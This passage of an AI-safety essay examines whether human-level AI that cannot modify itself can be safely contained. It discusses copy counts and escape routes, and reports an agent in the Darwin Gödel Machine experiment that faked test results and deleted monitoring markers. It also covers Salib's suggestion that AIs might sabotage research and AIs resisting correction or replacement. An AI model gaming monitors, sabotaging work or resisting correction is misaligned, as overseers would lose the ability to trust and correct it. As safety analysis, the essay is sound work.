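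His argument also depends heavily on the assumption that the AIs coordinate. Misaligned AIs might each care only about finishing their own task, and then a thousand copies would have a thousand separate aims and might get in each other's way. But copies share the training that produced their aims, so if one of them wants something a takeover would bring about, the others probably want it too.

### Hardware, blind spots and communication

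An obvious reply to Karnofsky is that copies need hardware, which the developer controls. This is true at first, but Byrnes lists four ways that could change: the AI escapes, someone leaks or steals it, other developers build their own, or the developer earns enough from it to rent computers worldwide. *Counting AGIs* answers that long-term contracts would tie up some of the world's computing power, and that only a few companies would be close to the frontier. Both points mainly concern how fast the number of copies would grow.

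An escaped AI might not need much hardware at first. Epoch AI's figures imply that the H100, one of the leading AI chips of 2025, delivered about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice. By Karnofsky's estimate of the computation each copy needs, that is enough to run two copies, although a large model may need several chips just to hold its weights. If a copy needs 1,000 times more computation, it would take about 400 chips to run. That many chips are hard to steal unnoticed, so the computation each copy needs affects how easily an AI could escape as well as how many copies could run.

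Another reply is that identical copies share blind spots. If an engineer misses a certain kind of fault 5% of the time, two engineers who err independently both miss it only 0.25% of the time, but two copies with the same weights might both miss it nearly 5% of the time. There is also some evidence that quantity is a poor substitute for ability on hard problems. Running more copies is one way of using more computation, and the January 2025 post reports that the accuracy of o1, o3's predecessor, on a mathematics competition rose in proportion to the logarithm of the computation it used. Each further gain of the same size therefore required multiplying the computation again.

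The copies' shared weaknesses make it less likely that 300 million of them could design weapons far beyond anything people can make. These weaknesses matter less for work that divides into many separate pieces, such as searching for security holes or running small businesses. They can also hurt defenders. If a firm uses one copy to monitor another, both may overlook the same attack, or both may have the same reason to let it through.

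People can also limit how many copies run and whether they communicate. This is the best of the replies, because a developer can count the copies on its own machines. Preventing communication is harder, since copies working for the same firm usually share files, email or a code repository, which can all carry messages. Copies with the same weights might arrive at the same plan independently if they notice the same opportunity. Separating the copies makes a joint plan harder to adjust once it has begun, but may not prevent one.

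### Adding a cap on copies

With a cap on the number of copies, the claim becomes that people can safely use a human-level AI if it cannot modify itself or start copies, and runs only in numbers its supervisors can handle. This is easier to defend than the original claim, but it is also a different sort of claim, because it limits the total work the AIs can do together and treats the ban on self-modification as one of several ways to enforce that limit.

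In the Cold Takes appendix, Karnofsky considers a world where people restrict human-level AI to a tiny share of computers, and thinks it might be even more dangerous in some ways. Any AI that got loose could use the remaining computers, with few other AIs competing for them. He quotes Carl Shulman's description of this as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI could hack into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, recruit some people, and use its earnings to rent more servers. If the number of copies doubled every month, one would become about a million in 20 months.

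Twenty months is a long time to escape notice, though, and the AI would first have to break out. A cap therefore helps a great deal against copies that people run deliberately, but hardly at all against copies they don't know about. To prevent those, the developer has to protect the weights, and one proposal is to limit how much data can leave the building. If the weights fill a terabyte and only a gigabyte may leave each day, smuggling them out takes nearly three years. The January 2025 post notes that such limits are harder to enforce for smaller models.

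The cap is also restrictive. Turchin considered more than a thousand humans' worth of work unsafe, while Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI alone was 7 million workers. A developer operating at that scale could stay under the cap only by dividing its AIs into about 7,000 groups that cannot work together, so keeping the groups separate is as important as the cap.

### Whether control is impossible in principle

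Yampolskiy argues more broadly that no method can fully control advanced AI, and that partial safety is not enough when human survival is at stake. But he studies the hardest case, a superintelligence that recursively improves itself, and leaves easier cases for future work. He reasons that anyone who could solve the hardest case could also solve the easier ones. Even if the hardest case is unsolvable, though, easier ones may not be, and he agrees that a program that only plays tic-tac-toe is fully controllable. A human-level AI that cannot modify itself lies between that program and a self-improving superintelligence.

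He also cites an argument that someone could always strip the safeguards from a safe AI and distribute the result. This challenges the fifth premise by giving a reason to doubt that one careful developer can protect the world, but it doesn't show that the developer cannot control its own system.

A related thesis is that no control method can contain self-sufficient learning machinery, which keeps adapting its own code and can maintain and reproduce its parts without people. A controller would have to detect the machinery's effects on the world, predict where they lead and correct the harmful ones. According to this argument, there are too many effects to track, and a larger controller only adds parts with effects of their own. Over time, the parts that persist would be those whose side effects happen to help them persist, as in natural selection. Machines can tolerate conditions that kill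 people, so the environment would gradually change to suit the machines until people could no longer live in it.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that control must be inadequate because it is incomplete. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without tracking every molecule of air. Adequate control is ruled out only if some lethal effect must escape correction, and a list of things that nobody can measure or compute perfectly does not show that.

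Even if the argument succeeds, it applies to a different kind of machine. A fixed system cannot adapt its own code, and it runs on chips from factories that need human workers. Natural selection also requires variation, which exact copies lack. Developers would introduce some variation by replacing one model with another, and competition might favour the models that were hardest to control, but people would be making those choices and could choose differently.

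## The case that self-modification cannot be separated from ordinary AI development

AI systems already do part of the work of developing the models that replace them. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) repeats Anthropic's figure that Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026. A ban on self-modification that covered this work would halt much of what an AI company does, while a ban that excluded it would still allow a fixed system to help build a much stronger successor. The third premise, that developers can prevent self-modification, requires a line somewhere between these two bans, and some people doubt that there is one.

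### The exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky

In the discussion under Yudkowsky's Arbital article on non-self-improving AI, Paul Christiano said he saw "no meaningful distinction" between self-modification and AI systems designing and building AI. He argued that researchers already use powerful software to do AI research, and that this software will get better, probably smoothly, until human involvement eventually stops helping. The research tools don't have to become a different kind of thing at any point in this process. Christiano added that better tools could increase or reduce people's control over the resulting AI, depending on the tools.

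Christiano then looked for a version of Yudkowsky's worry that he could accept. Suppose AI becomes extremely good at designing capable AI but is much worse at helping people control it. People would then need a method of control that keeps working on each new generation without help from the system that designed it. He agreed that this would be a serious problem, but he thought it would come from the AI's uneven abilities and have little to do with the design tools being AI systems themselves.

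Developers could respond by not using AI to design AI and making slower progress with weaker systems. Christiano thought this plan made sense, but saw it as another proposal to build inefficient AI and then coordinate so that nobody feels pressure to build efficient AI. He considered such plans "clearly doomed" unless the world becomes convinced that the situation is extraordinarily dire. If he is right, the third premise depends on the fifth, because a ban on self-modification is mostly an agreement to go slowly and lasts only as long as developers keep to it.

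Yudkowsky replied that these were the scenarios that worried him. He thinks that aligning an AI is harder than making it powerful, as steering a rocket is harder than fuelling it. His example was Eurisko, an early program that managed some self-improvement but left every problem of control to its author, Douglas Lenat. He expected AI systems that create AI algorithms to help "not at all" with alignment. He objected to AI-made algorithms that existing methods of monitoring and control no longer fit, but not to gradient descent, which people still understand. He therefore draws the line based on whether people can still follow what the system is doing, and much less on who or what made the change.

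Christiano agreed that researchers can check whether a new AI is more capable by running it, but may need a person to judge whether it is under control. Human judgement is slow and expensive, and goals that depend on it are vaguer. Control might therefore be the part of the work where people keep an advantage over AI for longest, but Christiano did not see why AI would help with it "not at all". He also granted that keeping the same designs for longer can make control easier in some respects, and that keeping up with many rounds of redesign makes it materially harder. But he maintained that if people can control this year's systems, letting those systems help design next year's adds no significant difficulty of its own.

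One of Christiano's arguments is weaker against the claim about fixed systems than it was against Yudkowsky. He wrote that if an AI designs a new AI without permission, people have "already lost the game", because the AI was already doing things they didn't want. This is persuasive if safety depends on the AI having the right aims, but the claim assumes the AI may have the wrong aims and relies on containment to limit the damage. Developers can repair billing records that a misaligned coding agent corrupts, but if the agent builds a stronger one, nobody has tested the containment against it. Christiano acknowledged that the distinction would matter if such a system could grow powerful fast enough to turn a local failure into a catastrophe, though he thought this required an extreme view of how fast AI would advance.

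### Tools that change how an AI thinks

Even a developer who has defined what counts as self-modification may not be able to stop an AI from getting around a ban on it. Yudkowsky compares such workarounds to calculators, which people built because they could not edit their own brains to think the way they wanted. An AI that wanted to think very differently from the way it does would keep finding substitutes for the forbidden changes, and its developers would have to keep catching them.

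Yudkowsky concludes that developers cannot get a non-self-improving AI just by intending to build one. They might also need progress on corrigibility, which means that an AI accepts correction without resisting it, and an AI whose way of thinking is close to the one it would choose for itself. These are demanding requirements for a claim that is supposed to hold even for misaligned systems.

The argument also doesn't depend on the AI having preferences about its own mind. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a programming agent called Live-SWE-Agent that changes its own scaffold, especially its tools, while it works on a software problem. Making a small tool is often the quickest way to finish a job. If the billing agent writes a script to search the firm's logs and deletes it that evening, it has done some programming, but if it saves the same script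 and uses it in every later job, it has changed its scaffold.

### Whether learning a fact counts

An older forum dispute was about what counts as self-modification. One participant argued that even learning a fact or making a promise could count, since the agent behaves differently afterwards. Another proposed counting only structural changes, leaving out beliefs, memories, movement and routine upkeep. Others suggested allowing only listed kinds of safe change, or locking some of the code, particularly the rules that determine what the AI finds rewarding.

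A more detailed proposal divided the AI into a part that thinks, a part that chooses between options, and a database of beliefs. The thinking part could write new code and store it in the database, but the choosing part would never have the option of installing it. Critics asked what would stop the AI from creating a new version of itself elsewhere. The proposer agreed that uploading code to another computer would amount to self-modification, and assumed that developers would make the AI safe before letting it out.

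Someone else argued that the database alone could be enough for an AI to modify itself. A system that can read and write a memory can use it to run a program, so an AI might assemble new ways of thinking out of its stored beliefs. He also thought that most designs for general AI change themselves as they think, so switching off self-modification would amount to a lobotomy.

Large language models reason and write programs with their weights fixed, which shows that he was wrong about the lobotomy. But his point about memory applies even more directly to them, because they follow instructions in ordinary language, so a note can work as code. Suppose the billing agent saves the note "the test server is down on Sundays". The note states a fact, but an agent that reads it may well ignore failed tests on Sundays, just as if it had been instructed to. A rule that restricts instructions but exempts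 facts would therefore be hard to apply by looking at the notes.

### Improvement without a self-modifying agent

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI development does not need agents that modify themselves. AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, writing benchmarks and designing chips. Separate AI services can do these tasks because none requires a system that can do everything. Developers could combine all of these abilities in one self-modifying agent, but this would make the engineering harder without improving the results.

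On this view, developing a new capability means building a system that has it, and the system that builds it can stay unchanged. If the firm wants its coding agent to handle tax rules, a development service can collect data from every copy of the agent, produce an upgraded version, test it and release it. Each released version can be a fixed piece of software. Drexler thinks people overlook this because learning and competence go together in humans. But the two can be separate even in humans, since an expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories might still solve difficult problems.

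This is encouraging for anyone who wants to run a fixed system, because good engineering normally produces one, but keeping each system fixed may not keep AI at human level. The services that improve AI also improve one another, which Drexler calls the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. The whole collection could become more capable even if every service obeyed a ban on modifying itself. Drexler expects that people can control the pace through guidance and monitoring that operate outside the central research process, but they would be controlling a development programme, and a rule about individual agents would contribute little.

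*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws the same boundary. It models self-improvement in a whole research and development system, which includes the AI models, the processes that train and test their successors, and possibly the human researchers. The important quantity in this model is how much of an AI's contribution passes evaluation and ends up in the next system. That share can be high even when people do a lot of the work, if they assess and use the AI's contributions efficiently, and it can be low in a highly autonomous process whose output keeps failing its tests.

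Drexler's separation of services has also become harder to assume. He expected different kinds of services to be substantially distinct systems, but a company can now use one general model to write training code, design tests and review the results. These services may then share the same weights and differ only in their instructions and permissions.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Some developers might try to avoid these difficulties with a simple rule that forbids changes to the weights and allows everything else. An experiment from 2025 shows how much such a rule would permit. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let a coding agent rewrite its own scaffold while the model inside it stayed frozen. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for an AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are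 impossible in practice, so the new system tries each change and measures the result. It keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only one, and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
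4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The researchers tested the agents on SWE-bench, which contains problems from real software projects, and Polyglot, which contains exercises in several programming languages. The first agent had only a command line and a crude editor that replaced whole files. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on one of the benchmarks, the best agents could edit individual passages, make several attempts at a task, and use a model to choose the best one. The researchers also ran the first agent and the best one with other models to see whether the gains carried over.

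| Benchmark | Model inside the agent | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (subset) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used during the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench (subset) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench (subset) | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot (full) | o3-mini, used during the search | 14.2% | 30.7% |

A ban that covered only changes to weights would have allowed all of this. The agent more than doubled its score on both benchmarks, and its new scaffold helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet even more than the model used to develop it. A developer who replaces the model but keeps the scaffold therefore keeps much of the improvement.

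Some evidence also suggests that the agents got better at improving themselves, since progress tapered off quickly in a control run where the original agent made all the edits. But the first agent was deliberately simple, and the best one was only about as good as the leading open-source human-designed agent and worse than the best proprietary ones. Zhang and colleagues note that the underlying model limits what the system can do. The experiment shows an agent catching up with good human engineering, which is well short of runaway self-improvement.

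A smaller experiment in the same paper is more worrying for people who want to monitor such agents. The model sometimes made up the output of a test run, including a report that all the tests had passed, without running anything. The researchers set the system to fix this. Its scaffold recorded a special marker whenever the agent actually used a tool, and a hidden checker looked for cases where the model had written the marker itself. One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the checker found nothing wrong and the model could go on inventing test runs. An agent allowed to edit its scaffold can damage any part of it that is used for monitoring, even if the agent is only trying to raise its score.

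### The 2026 follow-ups

People had written the Darwin Gödel Machine's procedure for choosing what each parent should work on, and the system could not change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure part of the code that the agent could edit, again with frozen models. The new system's score on Polyglot rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to its predecessor's. It also improved at tasks outside programming. When the task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, its score rose from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for an existing agent that people had built for this purpose. The starting score of 0 is misleading, since the first agent failed only because it gave its answers in the wrong format.

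When the researchers stopped the system from changing its improvement procedure, the typical run on the paper task stayed at 0. They also took procedures that had developed on paper review and robotics and applied them to a new task, grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems. The original procedure had typically produced no improvement on that task in 50 rounds, but the transferred procedures produced a substantial improvement. The improvements included a lasting memory and a way of tracking performance, both ordinary pieces of software. This comes closer to recursive self-improvement than the 2025 experiment did. But Zhang and colleagues note in *Hyperagents* that the tasks and evaluation methods were fixed, and that the results do not establish improvement that accelerates or continues without limit.

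*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several similar systems from other groups, including SICA, in which one agent does the tasks and also edits its entire codebase. According to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), it is still unclear how well such loops can make frontier AI research more efficient. So far, these systems are a reason to include the scaffold in any ban on self-modification, but only weak evidence of how much an agent could improve by changing its scaffold.

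### Where the line could go

Christiano's view of the terminology has largely prevailed. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that the "self" in self-improvement is purely structural, meaning only that the process feeds back into itself. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) counts it as self-improvement whether an AI improves its own files or builds an entirely new system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise distinguishes recursive improvement from one AI rewriting itself, and adds that anyone who calls such a process autonomous must specify how much human involvement remains and where.

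Even without the literal meaning of "self", some distinctions remain useful, such as whether a change lasts. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of change: local improvements that end with the task, changes that carry over into later work, and changes to the procedures that produce, test or admit future updates. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) similarly treats improvement as recursive if a change the system keeps alters how it makes the next one.

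It also matters who approves the change. Chen, Wang and Qu sort systems into three groups. In the first, a person reviews each change. In the second, automatic tests evaluate the changes, while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In the third, the system approves its own changes without human review. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey are about systems in the second group.

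Together, these give the most workable definition available. A system is fixed if changes that outlast the current job and affect how the system or its successor works take effect only after a person has reviewed them. The rule must also cover the tests used to judge changes, because an agent that can alter the tests can get any change approved. For the coding agent, the rule works out roughly as follows.

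| What the agent does | Does it outlast the job? | Could it affect later improvements? | Does a person have to review it first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects its own draft of a repair | No | No | No |
| Saves a note that a server is down | Yes | Rarely | Yes, though people could approve routine notes as a class |
| Saves a search script for later jobs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edits the program that launches it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
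| Edits the tests that judge such edits | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the most care |
| Writes training code for next year's model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This is stricter than current research practice. The Darwin Gödel Machine would fail, since automatic tests decided which agents entered the archive. The definition also covers a case that a commenter raised at the end of the Arbital discussion, in which an agent keeps finding better features in its data and training itself on them. The commenter was unsure whether this agent modifies itself, since it never rewrites its code. Under this definition it does, because what it learns persists and changes how it works.

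Other cases are unclear. In Drexler's model, a development service pools data from every copy of a system to produce the next version. The billing agent would affect its successor just by doing its job, even if it never touched training code. People can review the decision to use the data, but they can't read millions of records, and a misaligned agent might leave things in them that reviewers would miss.

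Chen, Wang and Qu mention AI systems that discover algorithms later used in the infrastructure for building AI. An engineer who approves an agent's faster method for multiplying matrices may not know that another team will use it to train the agent's successor. A rule requiring review of everything that might eventually help AI research would cover a large part of computing, but exempting general-purpose software would leave many such improvements unreviewed.

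Review can also work at every step and still not keep AI at human level. Suppose an engineer understands each proposed change to the agent and its successor, and approves it because it is useful. No system has changed itself without permission, but after enough approvals the firm may be running something far more capable than the original agent. To keep AI at human level, people would also have to reject improvements that they understand and want.

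## The case that AI systems would themselves avoid self-improvement

People who want to prevent self-modification usually assume that an AI would improve itself if it could. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gives the standard argument for this. It lists self-improvement as one of several "drives", meaning tendencies that an advanced AI of any design will have unless its builders deliberately counteract them.

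In a talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. Improving its algorithms early would help it in every later game. The same is true of a system that wants to prove theorems or sell insurance. The article *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also concludes that if AIs can improve themselves, "they probably will".

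The robot also has a reason to protect its goals. Omohundro describes goals with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the system prefers. Suppose the robot considers turning itself into one that plays checkers. Its current utility function values chess, and the change would lead to hardly any chess games, so it declines. This assumes the robot judges the future by its present goals. If it judged each future by the goals it would have by then, it might switch to goals that are easier to satisfy.

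The two drives conflict when a change would make the system more capable but might also alter its goals. Omohundro said that even a subtle change of goals could be bad for the rest of the system's existence, and he expected such systems to study themselves closely before changing anything. But he thought they would then go ahead, and that trying to stop them was "a hopeless task". A system without access to its own machine code could build a proxy to do the forbidden computations, or add a layer of software on top of its code and make the changes there.

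In his slides, Omohundro states as a theorem that rational systems won't change their utility functions. One of its assumptions is that the mind is outside the environment it acts on, which is false of a program that can edit the computer it runs on. He also accepts that real systems aren't fully rational, because full rationality takes too much computation. The theorem is a reason to think that an AI wouldn't replace its goals on purpose, but it doesn't rule out an AI losing them by accident while trying to become smarter.

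### Salib's argument

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks this danger would usually be enough to keep an AI from improving itself. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) applies the standard argument for fearing advanced AI to an AI that is deciding whether to build a better one. According to that argument, a capable AI can have any goal, almost any goal gives it reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, and it is hard to make its goals match its maker's. The argument applies whether the maker is a human or an AI. When Salib writes that an AI "fears" its successor, he means only that it would act as if it did.

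An AI could give its successor its own objective function, the formula that scored its behaviour in training, but this advantage over people would not always prevent the two systems from competing. Salib imagines an AI trained to make paperclips. If the function rewards each system only for the paperclips it makes itself, the successor would be a stronger competitor for the same metal. The AI could avoid this by having both systems share a single score, or by retraining itself so that there is only one system.

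Salib argues that this could still fail, because the AI may not care about the score. Training often gives an AI goals that were only correlated with the reward during training, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In an experiment he cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required one key. During training there were always more chests than keys. When the researchers then gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

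The paperclip AI may similarly have learned to value bending metal, because that was how it earned its reward. A more capable successor might discover that casting is faster and come to value casting instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would consider it a dangerous failure. To prevent this, the first AI would have to find its own goals among billions of weights and ensure that the successor kept them. People can't yet find a network's goals in its weights either.

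Some improvements need no retraining. An AI could copy itself, and the copies would have the same goals, but if the goal is to be the one that bends metal, each copy would try to get the metal for itself. Salib expects such goals to be common because training normally rewards a system for what it does itself. If he is right, many copies would also find it harder to cooperate against people. He accepts that faster hardware would be a relatively low-risk improvement for the AI, though it might require a chip factory, which people would be more likely to notice.

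### The order in which abilities appear

Salib thinks that whether an AI avoids self-improvement depends on three abilities: improving itself, recognising that an improved system might not share its goals, and aligning an improved system, or ensuring that it does share them. An AI will go ahead if it can't recognise the risk, or if it can remove the risk by aligning the improved system. The abilities can appear in six orders. Salib rates the danger of each order twice, first taking the order as given and then also considering what the world would have to be like for that order to be likely.

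| Order of appearance | What the AI does | Danger | Danger if this order is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves itself until it recognises the risk, then waits until it can align a successor | Moderate | Moderate or high |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves itself without stopping | High | Low |
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low | Low |
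| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it has both other abilities | Low | Low |
| Align, recognise, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High | Low |
| Align, improve, recognise | Improves itself as soon as it can | High | Low |

Salib expects AI systems to become able to recognise the risk of self-improvement first, then to improve themselves, and then to align the improved systems, because easier abilities should usually appear first. To recognise the risk, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it must understand this and also be able to do advanced AI research. Alignment is harder still, because aligned systems are only one of many kinds of capable system that an AI could build. Salib points out that most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance AI research, and nobody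 has solved alignment. GPT-4 could already explain the argument, including how it applies to an AI's own successor.

Salib thinks that most of the dangerous orders would be likely only in a world that is safe for other reasons. If alignment usually came before self-improvement, it would have to be easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so they would probably solve alignment soon. If alignment came before recognising the risk, it would have to happen more or less by itself. Salib grants that this would be bad if a successor automatically adopted whatever goals its maker had, but he finds it hard to think of a mechanism. Training one model on another's answers, which developers often do, is at least one candidate, because the new model may well pick up some of the old one's aims along with its abilities.

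Salib's first set of ratings gives "recognise, align, improve" a low rating and "align, recognise, improve" a high one, but in both cases the AI can align a successor before it can build one. The AI would start improving itself at the same point in both, so it's hard to see why one is safer.

Salib predicts that progress will level off for a while when AI reaches roughly human level, at least if the AIs get to decide. People and AIs would then both be trying to solve alignment. If people solved it first, they could align the existing systems before any of them improved, whereas an AI that solved it first could build successors that shared its goals.

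This complicates plans like Omohundro's and Karnofsky's to have limited systems do safety research. A misaligned AI that learns how to align a successor with people's goals has probably learned much of what it needs to align one with its own. The research could therefore end the pause early. Salib's claim in a podcast from Lawfare, which published the paper, was more modest than his title. He said the danger of recursive self-improvement should be "somewhat lower" than in the standard story if AIs first learn to recognise the risk.

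### Löb's theorem

An AI could confidently improve itself if it could prove that its successor was safe. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this possibility in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents". LessWrong's *tiling agents* explains that an agent tiles itself if it creates a similar or slightly better version, which then does the same, in a repeating pattern. The first agent has to trust all the later ones without checking their decisions individually, because if it could predict everything a successor would do, the successor would hardly be smarter. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this requirement the Vingean principle.

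Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. T includes enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. The agent wants to build a cleverer successor that uses T and follows the same rule. This looks like the easiest possible case, but the agent gets stuck:

1. It needs to prove in T that everything the successor does will be safe.
2. It knows that the successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
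3. To conclude that the action really is safe, it needs the principle "if T proves P, then P is true", where P is the statement that the action is safe.
4. Löb's theorem says that T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only if T can already prove P.
5. The agent can therefore use the principle only for actions whose safety T can prove directly. It can't approve the successor's unknown actions in general.

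Logicians write □P for "T proves P" and ⊢ for "proves". In this notation, Löb's theorem is that if T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P. When P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, "if T proves P, then P" amounts to the statement that T is consistent, so Löb's theorem implies Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves L, then P". If T proves L, it also proves that it proves L, and P follows from those two statements, so T proves P. This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves P". Now suppose that T also proves "if T proves P, then P". Then T proves "if T proves L, then P", which is equivalent to L. So T proves L, and therefore proves P.

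The agent could still trust a successor that used a weaker formal system, because a stronger system can prove a weaker one reliable. But that successor would need a still weaker system for its own successor, so each round of self-improvement would produce an agent that could prove less than the one before.

The obstacle applies to agents that need proofs, and today's large models don't work like that. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle doesn't affect agents that reason with probabilities. They say an agent trusts another agent, or its own later self, if it doesn't want to modify that agent when given the opportunity. Their first theorem shows that if an agent chooses in advance what to do in every situation it might meet, any plan that includes self-modification has an equivalent that produces the same outward behaviour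 without it. If only behaviour affects the outcome, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Real agents can't plan everything in advance, so Demski and colleagues also consider an agent that makes one decision at a time. They get a similar result by assuming that its decisions never work against one another. They find this unsatisfying because the agent trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good. They also try more realistic assumptions, but present all their results as sketches.

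None of this shows that an AI would turn down extra ability. In the model, modifying an agent changes what it does in particular situations, not how quickly or how well it thinks. Real AIs would have much more to gain from a modification, and an AI that was satisfied with good odds could modify itself without a proof.

### When an AI might improve itself anyway

How likely a successor must be to share the AI's goals depends on what the AI expects to happen if it stays as it is. Suppose it has a chance p of achieving its goals unchanged. A successor would share those goals with probability q, and would then achieve them with probability s. If a successor with different goals is worth nothing to the original, building one makes sense when qs is greater than p. With p at 80% and s at 99%, the AI should build the successor only if q is above about 81%. But if the firm is about to replace the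 AI, p might be only 5%, and q would need to be just over 5%.

Salib says that people are likely to stop running old models once they have better ones, and treats this as a reason for AIs to obstruct AI research. But an AI that expects to be replaced also has a reason to gamble on a successor. So does a misaligned AI under strict containment, since it has little chance of getting what it wants by staying as it is. Good containment may therefore make an AI less reluctant to improve itself.

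The AI can also choose improvements that are unlikely to affect its goals. Salib's argument is most convincing for retraining, which changes the weights in ways that nobody can fully read, and much less convincing for a better editor or a saved search script. The Darwin Gödel Machine made all its gains through changes of this second kind. An AI that did retrain itself could do so in small steps and keep backups. Salib, commenting on a forum as petersalib, answered that the changed system would want to keep its new goals and refuse to go back, and that the original might not see the change coming. This is a good answer for retraining, but a weaker one for scripts, which an AI can read before using.

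Some systems' goals may be too short-term for the argument to apply. If the billing agent only wants to finish today's job, it has no reason to care what goals next year's model has, but a better launch program helps it now. Karnofsky suggested giving AIs short-term goals as a safety measure. That may be a good idea for other reasons, but it removes the motive to avoid self-improvement that Salib relies on.

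An AI that can explain a risk may still not act on it. People who understand the argument for AI risk build more capable AI anyway, partly because they expect their rivals to. Salib thinks AIs might cooperate better, since there may be only a few of them at first, copies can predict one another, and AIs might be able to show each other their code. But even if almost all AIs declined to build a successor, a single exception might be enough to create the danger. If 100 AIs could each build a successor, and each independently had a 99% chance of declining, the chance that all of them declined would be only about 37%.

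Developers can also improve an AI regardless of what it wants, and they already use AI systems to help build new ones. A reluctant AI could refuse to help, or it could sabotage the work. Salib suggests that AIs might corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code or produce false results that lead to dead ends, and that this might save people from building a superintelligence. But secretly damaging a developer's work is the kind of behaviour that containment is supposed to prevent. An AI that wants to keep its goals also has a reason to resist when people try to correct them.

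Salib sets aside narrow systems that people might use to improve AI but that aren't aware of their own goals. He considers them a serious danger, but doesn't count their work as self-improvement because his argument is about AIs that pursue goals of their own. The third premise, that developers can prevent self-modification, has to cover these systems too. If a coding agent edits its own launch program because an engineer told it to, it has modified itself, whether or not it could understand Salib's argument.

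The third premise is therefore somewhat easier to satisfy, but only when an AI with lasting goals is considering secretly retraining itself or building a new model. Developers still can't safely remove any controls in that case, because an AI planning to improve itself could also claim that it didn't want to. If nine out of ten AIs considering this held back, the risk from secret retraining would fall by about 90%, but the risk from saved scripts, edited launch programs and improvements ordered by the developer would stay about the same.

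## Whether AI needs self-improvement to pass human level

People already make AI more capable with larger training runs and better algorithms, and there is no known reason why either should stop working at human level. This weakens the second premise, that a human-level system would gain dangerous power chiefly by modifying itself. Even if an AI declined to improve itself, as Salib expects many AIs to do, its developers would still want a better model.

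A rough calculation shows how far this could take them without help from AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The paper estimates that the index rises by about 6.5 points whenever a model's effective computation grows by a factor of 2.7. Effective computation is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. According to estimates cited in the paper, training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the computation needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year. Together, these trends add about 16 to 18 points a year. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025.

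More than half of that gain comes from computation, and the figure for algorithms dates from 2024, when AI did little of the research. So people could probably make an advance of this size about once a year without self-improvement, provided they could keep buying that much more hardware.

Suppose the billing firm's coding agent is fixed, and a year later its maker offers a model that is 16 points better. The old agent is no more dangerous than before, so the premise may still be true of that agent. But the firm will probably want the new model, and a ban on self-modification doesn't prevent it from switching.

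### No single human level

It is also unclear which model a developer would have to stop at. Cunningham and colleagues summarise developers' reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people had 8 to 40 hours, but solved few of the complex debugging problems. When Anthropic compared Claude's decisions in AI research with human researchers', Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

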